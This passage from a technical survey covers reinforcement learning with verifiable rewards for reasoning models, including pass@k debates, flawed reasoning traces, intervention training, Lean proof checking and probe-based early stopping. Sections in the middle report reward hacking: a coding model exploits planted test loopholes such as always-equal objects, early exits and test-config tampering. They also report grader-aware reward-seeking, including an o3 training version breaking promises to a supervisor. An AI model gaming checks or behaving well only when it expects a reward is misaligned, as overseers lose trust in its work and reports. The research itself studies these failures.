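By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was small on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 benchmarks, where the base model already found correct solutions within a few attempts. It had no advantage on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

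They also explain why a reward for answers alone can favor sound reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group, with $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning,} \qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for incorrect reasoning.}$$

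With $p_c=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are about +1.46 and −0.36. Correct reasoning gains on average whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. But this result is an average over the training problems, so training can still reinforce a flawed shortcut that reliably gives the right answer to some of them. After 180 steps of the paper's training run, the model answered almost all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained faulty reasoning.

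Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also saw the crossing in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. But they could read solutions to only a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more with an automatic judge, but the judge makes mistakes, and their main comparison used a single pair of models.

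*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Wang, Li and colleagues treat the chance of solving a problem as the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts. To test this, they invented four algebraic systems, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models became able to solve problems that had been out of reach, and the product of their step accuracies predicted success on whole problems, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximizes the average reward and can make a model worse at a few problems while improving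 it on many.

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, and conclude that training created a new ability. But a model with a 0.24% success rate would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. Given 1,024 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it could already solve the problem before training. For a user who wants one correct answer, raising the success rate from 0.24% to 17% is a large improvement under either description.

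Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that produce the improvement from RLVR. They ran a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, alongside its RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token.

| Who writes the solution | pass@1 |
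|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with its own most likely token at the points of disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at the points of disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The few borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the improvement. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was put on a good path, which fits the account of Yue and colleagues. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone. Accuracy on one attempt can therefore improve with less loss of variety than ordinary RLVR causes. The method runs both models at every token, so Zhang and colleagues use it to locate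 the improvement and do not propose it as a more efficient way to solve problems.

Standard RLVR still learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens with problems at the edge of a model's ability, which most require new reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum as the remedy, and it counts a model's reach as extended only if the model can solve previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts.

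### What a fixed check can miss

RLVR changes the model's weights, so the improvement lasts and benefits anyone who uses the model, including customers who see only the final answer. It doesn't require reading or changing hidden states while the model works. Because the check is fixed, it also avoids the learned scoring errors that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason, after seeing models exploit them in large-scale training.

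But this training requires a fixed check, and DeepSeek says a reliable one is hard to build for tasks such as writing. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because the model might learn to exploit them if trained for longer. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

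A check can also accept work that fails the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how a model learns to exploit this. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on about 3,200 programming problems, with a deliberately flawed set of tests as the reward. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail it, or tamper with the tests' configuration file. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

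The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the programs were *hacks*, which passed the flawed tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model about a fixed set of programs throughout training, and had two other language models score its replies. Signs that it could tell whether a program was correct appeared at about step 27, signs that it could predict what the flawed tests would accept at step 47, and signs that it could explain how to exploit the difference at step 103. Frequent hacking began later, at step 164. The same abilities could be read from the hidden states a few steps before they appeared in the replies. The scores also helped to forecast hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with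 high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

At step 180 the researchers changed the reward. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model moved to the third. When they rewarded only programs that passed the complete tests, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and then to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This shows that a period of accurate rewards can stop the behavior without removing what the model learned, although a quick return is not surprising in a model that had already been hacking in 40% of its attempts. The loopholes were known and planted, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how often such training goes wrong in practice.

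A related worry applies even when the check and the task agree. A model may learn to do what it expects the *grader*, the program that scores its attempts, to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, such a model is indistinguishable from one that does what its developers want, and training has no reason to prefer either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the procedure:

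1. Generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behavior and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Generate a second set with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behavior. If it follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is *reward-seeking* on those tasks.

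The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, in a version without safety training. They first used coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested conflicts between the grader and each of three other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), as well as conflicts among those three, which took 36 fine-tuned copies per stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's choices favored the grader more at later stages. Results for conflicts among the other three parties changed little, so the trend does not simply reflect a growing tendency to act on any new belief. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

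In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

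The 87% is close to the late model's rate before training on any documents. The large difference therefore comes mainly from the other copy, which kept its promise far more often after training on documents that said the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues infer that the late model's good behavior may depend on what it expects the grader to reward.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

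These experiments used unreleased training stages and specially altered models, but frontier models show signs of similar behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their traces about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's hidden states also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned grading.

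## Right answers reached by wrong steps

A check on the final answer gives full credit to any trace that ends in the right number, even one that got there through a mistake. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and reported two error rates for each version. *Final-answer error* is the share of all problems with a wrong answer. *Trace error* is the share of right answers whose trace contains at least one wrong step. They counted trace error only among right answers because a simple check of the final answer already catches the wrong ones but misses mistakes in the steps that led to a right one.

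The researchers trained one version of the model to imitate solutions written by people. Another version saw five worked examples and otherwise learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Human raters read 200 solutions with right answers from each version.

| Learned from | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
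|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions have nearly equal answer accuracy, but the first gave a right answer with a flawed trace on about 15% of all problems, and the second on about 9%. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Some of the mistakes were also mild. In one example, the model correctly works out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but writes in one step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

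The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its judgments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognize sound steps because doing so is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

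Some later studies found far higher rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Language models scored the steps, and a trace counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8 out of 1. Under that rule, one wrong step makes a four-step trace count as flawed (0.75) but not a six-step trace (0.83), so the figure is not comparable with trace error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual review of 455 olympiad problems, which are much harder. The review found fully correct solutions behind only 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 and none of those from DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a right answer can be weak evidence of a correct solution when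 the problem is hard for the model.

Difficulty also matters during training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score the reasoning in traces with right answers only. Scores were lower on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved beforehand, and they stayed low throughout training on problems it failed to learn. Wen and colleagues had shown that rewarding right answers favors sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning is more likely to produce them. On the problems the model failed to learn, that advantage seems too small to help.

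### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace can also be irrelevant to the answer. The model may have chosen its answer before writing the first step, in which case checking the steps reveals little about how the model reached it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether RLVR reduces or worsens this problem.

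*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut a trace of $T$ tokens off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave after the full trace. They then compare each $p_k$ with the final $p_T$:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a four-token trace gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, the first two terms are 0.53 each and the last two are zero, so CIR is 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0 and the trace made no difference.

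*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without earlier RLVR, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, with 20,000 examples of each. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the others, reasoning did 18 points better. A small Llama model, trained on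 a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

Both measures reliably rose, rather than declined, on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because the model could not solve these problems without working through them. The result is therefore evidence mainly about small models on puzzles that they can learn to answer by shortcut, not about all reasoning models.

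Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RLVR. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 traces per task raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of training. Accuracy had stalled at about 30% without these traces, and it reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The second remedy needs no stronger model. It adds SR or CIR to the reward:

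$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy was about the same as under the ordinary reward. A model could inflate its SR by restating the question in its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with these restatements removed, and the gains remained.

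In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) reward a reasoning trace for helping another model. A fixed second model attempts each problem with and without the trace. They multiply the difference in its success rate by a quality score from a learned reward model. Compared with rewarding correct results alone, this raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points in programming and 0.8 to 4.5 points in mathematics. Accuracy measures only final results, so these gains don't establish that the steps contain fewer mistakes.

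### Replacing the first wrong step

RLVR has the opposite problem with failed traces, because GRPO penalizes their correct steps along with the wrong ones. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called *credit assignment*. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 26 problems on which a trained model's solution had an identifiable decisive step. The untrained model wrote that step in failed attempts at all 26 problems, and on nine of them it used the step correctly before going wrong elsewhere.

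Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, propose a way to use such attempts, which they call Intervention Training. It needs a reference solution for each training problem, and works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model compares its trace with the reference solution, step by step, and identifies the first wrong step.
3. It writes a replacement for that one step. The researchers discard replacements that give away the final answer.
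4. The model continues from the replacement without seeing the reference solution.

In the shopping problem from the beginning, the model would keep "four pens cost 12", replace "6 × 5 = 35" with "6 × 5 = 30", and go on from there. In symbols, if the first error in trace $y$ is at step $t^*$ and $\tilde y_{t^*}$ is its replacement, the model draws the rest of the solution from

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid x,\; y_{<t^*},\; \tilde y_{t^*}),$$

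where $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t^*}$ the steps before the error. The method relies on comparison being easier than solution: a model that can't solve a problem may still notice where its attempt departs from a correct one.

The researchers tried this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 334 competition problems, each of which it had failed 128 times. The average reward in the table is the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

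| Where the model continues from | Problems solved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 of 334 | 0.0984% |
| The steps before the error | 31 of 334 | 0.0726% |
| The same steps and the error | 29 of 334 | 0.0713% |
| The same steps and a replacement | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |
| As above, but replacement written without the reference solution | 47 of 334 | 0.171% |
| As above, but replacement written by a 30-billion-parameter model with the reference | 101 of 334 | 2.87% |

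Replacing the error raised the average reward from 0.0713% to 1.56% and the number of problems solved from 29 to 80. That is twice the 40 problems the model solved by starting over. Most of that benefit came from the reference solution, since the model solved only 47 problems without it.

The reported average rewards don't quite fit the stated 32 continuations per problem. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successes out of 10,688 continuations, or 0.27%, which is higher than the reported averages. Those averages would fit 128 continuations per problem, so the 22-fold increase in average reward is less certain than the increase in problems solved.

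Yang and colleagues collected replacements for 1,076 problems, keeping a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it succeeded. They fine-tuned the model on the correct early steps and the replacement, but left out the continuation. In a trial on 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202. Leaving out the early steps reduced this to 162, and including the continuation reduced it to 111. They suggest that copying complete solutions narrows the range of attempts the model makes later. They followed fine-tuning with 400 steps of ordinary GRPO.

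| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| RL alone | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Rewritten full solutions, then RL | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

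All four are sets of hard competition problems. The first two columns give the percentage solved in one attempt, and the next two give the percentage solved at least once in eight attempts. The paper's averages, 28.26 for RL alone and 33.72 with InT, also include the reward on the training problems, where InT helped most. On just the four benchmarks, InT leads RL alone by 3 points. The 14-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench that the paper emphasizes is over the untrained model, and RL alone gained nearly 12 points. That test used only 40 selected problems.

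Fine-tuning on the reference solutions left the model worse than no training at all, even after RL. The model would be unlikely to write solutions this way itself, and learning to imitate them disrupts what it already does well. By contrast, an InT example is mostly the model's own text, with a replacement usually under 200 tokens.

InT is still an outcome-based method. It edits text during training, never reads or changes a hidden state, and isn't used when the finished model answers a user. It also has the same weakness as the final-answer check, because a replacement counts as successful if some continuation ends in the right answer, even if the steps in between are wrong. It improves credit assignment by teaching the model what to write at the point where it went wrong, even on problems where all its own attempts fail.

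*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction during reinforcement learning, for models that use tools. When every attempt at a task fails, the model rereads an attempt with access to the grading criteria, rewrites the harmful step and continues from there. In one telephone-support task, for example, the model kept trying to operate a tool that only the customer could use. The method discards corrections that reveal the criteria or that the model would be very unlikely to write unaided. Like InT, it works entirely on text, and it outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on five benchmarks.

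### When every step must pass

When the output is a formal proof, a right answer nearly guarantees sound steps. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. A small trusted program, the *kernel*, accepts the result only if every inference follows from the rules of logic. A proof that relied on 6 × 5 = 35 would fail, however plausible its conclusion. The kernel checks only the proof, so the notes a model writes while looking for one can still contain mistakes.

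Lean can also assign credit during training, without a reference solution. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used it to mark the first tactic that fails in a failed proof. Tactics before it score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage at that tactic's first token.

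If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a valid tactic in a failed proof still loses credit, getting −0.30, only slightly better than the −0.35 for an invalid one. This may help explain the small gains. With 64 attempts per problem, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, compared with about 57.9% when rewarded only for complete proofs. On ProofNet, which has undergraduate mathematics, the model did not improve.

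Rewarding tactics without rewarding the finished proof worked less well, because a valid step may lead nowhere. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a related weakness in ordinary text, where a very small model trained only on step rewards often contradicted itself from one step to another. *ProofGap* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, given eight attempts, each filled 87.9% of single gaps in formal proofs but proved only 21.4% and 13.9% of the complete exercises, respectively.

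Models do much better when they can revise a proof using Lean's error messages. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with no special training for proofs. The model tries steps in Lean, corrects them and submits a complete file. A separate program then confirms that the theorem is unchanged, rejects proofs with unfinished parts or added assumptions, and runs the proof through Lean's kernel again. Without these checks, a model could pass by weakening the theorem or assuming what it had to prove.

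EUREKA proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult American university competition, at an average cost of 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts. Several systems built on closed models have proved all 672. Across eight benchmarks, EUREKA's first runs proved 83.4% of 2,012 entries, and further runs raised this to 94.2%. Extra attempts cost money but do not make the selected proof less reliable, because a proof checker, unlike the learned verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, does not become worse at selection when there are more candidates.

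The checker can't determine whether the theorem expresses the question that someone meant to ask. Suppose a person translates the shopping problem into Lean but swaps the two prices. Lean will then accept a valid proof that the change from 50 dollars is 50 − (4 × 5 + 6 × 3) = 12 dollars, although the customer should get 8.

Such mistakes occur in published benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues found 12 formal statements that EUREKA could refute, including one about a program that lacked a necessary condition. But refutation exposes only false statements, so someone has to compare a true statement with the original question to notice that it differs from the intended one. Assumptions also need checking. In a benchmark on random processes, about three quarters of the theorems assume properties of certain objects because Lean's mathematical library does not yet define those objects. The kernel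 verifies what follows from these properties but does not check whether they are the right ones.

Most reasoning has no formal statement. For proofs in ordinary language, the usual substitute for formal checking is to have another language model judge the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that such judges had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on valid and on invalid proofs, of 76.6% to 87.7%. Changing the judge's instructions could lower it by as much as 27 points.

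## Probes that score a trace while it is being written

A probe reads hidden states that the writing model already computes, so unlike a language model that judges a proof, it can score a trace after every step with almost no extra computation. The software can use these scores to end a trace early, choose which of several traces to continue, or weight a final vote.

### Stopping when an answer is probably right

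Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep rechecking it or trying other approaches. *Early exit* ends the trace sooner than the model would. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out a general scheme in which software checks the trace at chosen points. Once a check passes, the software inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, and the model gives its answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to predict whether the intermediate answers in a trace are correct. They split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new attempt. Another language model then found the intermediate answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The probe makes its prediction from the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's final token. It could be a small two-layer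 network, but a plain logistic regression was often enough.

The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. In each cell, the first number is the AUROC and the second is the *calibration error*, the average gap between the probability the probe gives and the share of answers that are right.

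| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe trained on MATH still ranks answers to the harder AIME problems fairly well, but its probabilities there are off by 28 percentage points on average. Early exit depends on a threshold, and a score of 0.85 no longer means an 85% chance of being right, so anyone who uses the probe on harder problems has to set the threshold again.

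On MATH, where the probe is well calibrated, stopping at the first intermediate answer that scored above 0.9 gave the same accuracy as the full traces, 88.6%, with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems in 500. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers and used about as many tokens. Early exit therefore saved tokens but did not raise accuracy. It can correct a result only when the model would otherwise have abandoned a right answer it had already written.

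Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model reached it. The probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at the end. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its best. AUROC is therefore the more informative measure here.

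The large token savings come from probes that read the trace as it develops. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) had the same kind of probe decide, before any reasoning, whether the model should write a trace at all. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this saved 17% of the tokens on GSM8K but only about 4% on MATH-500, and accuracy fell by less than a point on each. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it never saved more than 6%.

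*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares later methods that use different signals: hidden states, token probabilities or the agreement between successive trial answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) takes the answer to multiple-choice questions directly from the probe. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), using a probe to decide where to stop each trace lost less accuracy than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, and the difference was largest on AIME 2025.

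A probe may detect an answer that the model has not settled on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name, even if the model later rejects the candidate. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a classifier trained to stop a trace where the final answer first appears, sometimes fails for a related reason, because the model may give a different answer after the stop. It also needs a separate probe for each base model and works only if the answer appears in the trace, which may not happen in open-ended writing.

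### Dropping the weakest of many traces

A majority vote over 64 traces spends as much computation on the hopeless ones as on the promising ones. One way to save some of it is DeepConf, a method from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). It stops weak traces during generation without reading hidden states, using only the model's token probabilities. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines its confidence at position $i$ as the negative average log-probability of the $n$ most likely tokens:

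$$C_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_i(j) .$$

The confidence is high when one token has most of the probability, because the alternatives have very low probabilities. With $n=2$, it is 1.55 if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, and 0.75 if they have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45.

DeepConf averages the model's confidence in its tokens over a sliding window. It completes a few warm-up traces, sets a threshold from the lowest window average in each, and stops any later trace whose average falls below it. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the completed traces, weighted by their confidence.

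Token confidence has an obvious weakness, which is that a model can be confident about a wrong step. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, replaced it with a probe in a method called STEP. They treat each blank line as the end of a step and pass the last-layer hidden state at that point, $h_n$, through a network with one layer of 512 units:

$$\hat y_n = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_n + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

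ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For each language model, the researchers trained this scorer on 5,000 correct and 5,000 wrong traces that the model had written for older problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Every step gets the label of its whole trace, so in the shopping problem, the correct line "4 × 3 = 12" would count as a negative example because the trace ended in the wrong amount of change. Wrong traces tend to be longer and contribute more steps, so the researchers gave more weight to steps from correct traces.

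A trace's score is the average of its step scores so far. This average is steadier than the latest step's score, but it responds slowly to a late mistake. For example, a trace with 30 steps at 0.8 followed by five at 0.2 still averages 0.71.

STEP drops traces when it runs out of memory. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so that attention does not have to recompute them. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with each token, and 64 long traces can fill a 96-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). Ordinary software then suspends some traces, deletes or moves their caches, and later rebuilds them. STEP does the following instead:

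1. Start all 64 traces together.
2. Whenever a trace reaches a blank line, score the step and update the trace's average.
3. When the memory is full, delete the trace with the lowest average and free its cache.
4. When the remaining traces have finished, hold a score-weighted vote on the answer.

Liang and colleagues tested three open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), program comparison and logic. Compared with a majority vote over 64 traces, STEP reduced the time to reach an answer by 45% to 70% on average and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The table shows accuracy and time per problem for some combinations of model and task.

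| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 57.9%, 2,055 s | 62.5%, 1,313 s | 64.2%, 856 s |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7%, 1,430 s | 90.0%, 933 s | 88.3%, 675 s |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 54.3%, 228 s | 53.8%, 296 s | 55.7%, 209 s |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 62.9%, 2,891 s | 64.2%, 1,666 s | 66.3%, 1,061 s |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.1%, 484 s | 68.7%, 409 s | 68.2%, 378 s |
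| Phi-4 (14B), HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 65.9%, 2,467 s | 66.3%, 1,647 s | 67.1%, 637 s |

DeepConf was more accurate than STEP in two of the 15 combinations, Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 and DeepSeek-8B on GPQA-Diamond. It often wrote fewer tokens too, but usually took longer. Some of these differences are tiny. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 1.7-point gap between STEP and DeepConf on it is about half a problem per run.

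The time savings depend on long traces. On science, program comparison and logic, where traces are shorter, STEP saved only 8% to 22% with the two smaller models. A breakdown for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 shows why. The majority vote spent 1,256 seconds writing traces and another 1,526 seconds with suspended traces waiting for memory, while STEP spent 1,024 seconds writing and none waiting. Almost 90% of the time STEP saved was waiting time, which deleting random traces whenever the memory filled would also have removed. The speed is therefore evidence of good memory management, and accuracy is a better test of the probe.

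Liang and colleagues ran that test by scoring the same 64 finished traces in three ways. The process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that has to read each trace separately.

| Weights in the vote | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-4B, GPQA | DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | DeepSeek-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (majority vote) | 86.7 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
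| Process reward model | 87.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.3 | 71.7 | 66.4 |
| STEP scorer | 90.0 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 75.8 | 68.5 |

The small probe did best in all six columns, but it had been trained on traces by the same model on earlier problems from one of the competitions. The reward model had not, and Dontsov and colleagues had found it unreliable as a step-by-step guide for models that reason at length. The result therefore does not show that hidden states are inherently better than text. A fairer comparison would train the probe and the reward model on the same traces.

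Accuracy with all 64 traces was also at least as high as when STEP dropped some of them. On HMMT 2025, dropping traces lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 70.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.8% to 73.3% for DeepSeek-8B. The improvement over a majority vote therefore came from weighting the vote, and dropping traces reduced that improvement but made STEP faster.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) had earlier used hidden states to choose among finished answers. The paper describes AUROC as directly related to how well best-of-N works. That holds only if AUROC compares answers to the same question, but researchers usually calculate it over answers to many questions at once.

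Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each. A probe recognizes which question is hard but can't tell a good answer from a bad one:

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

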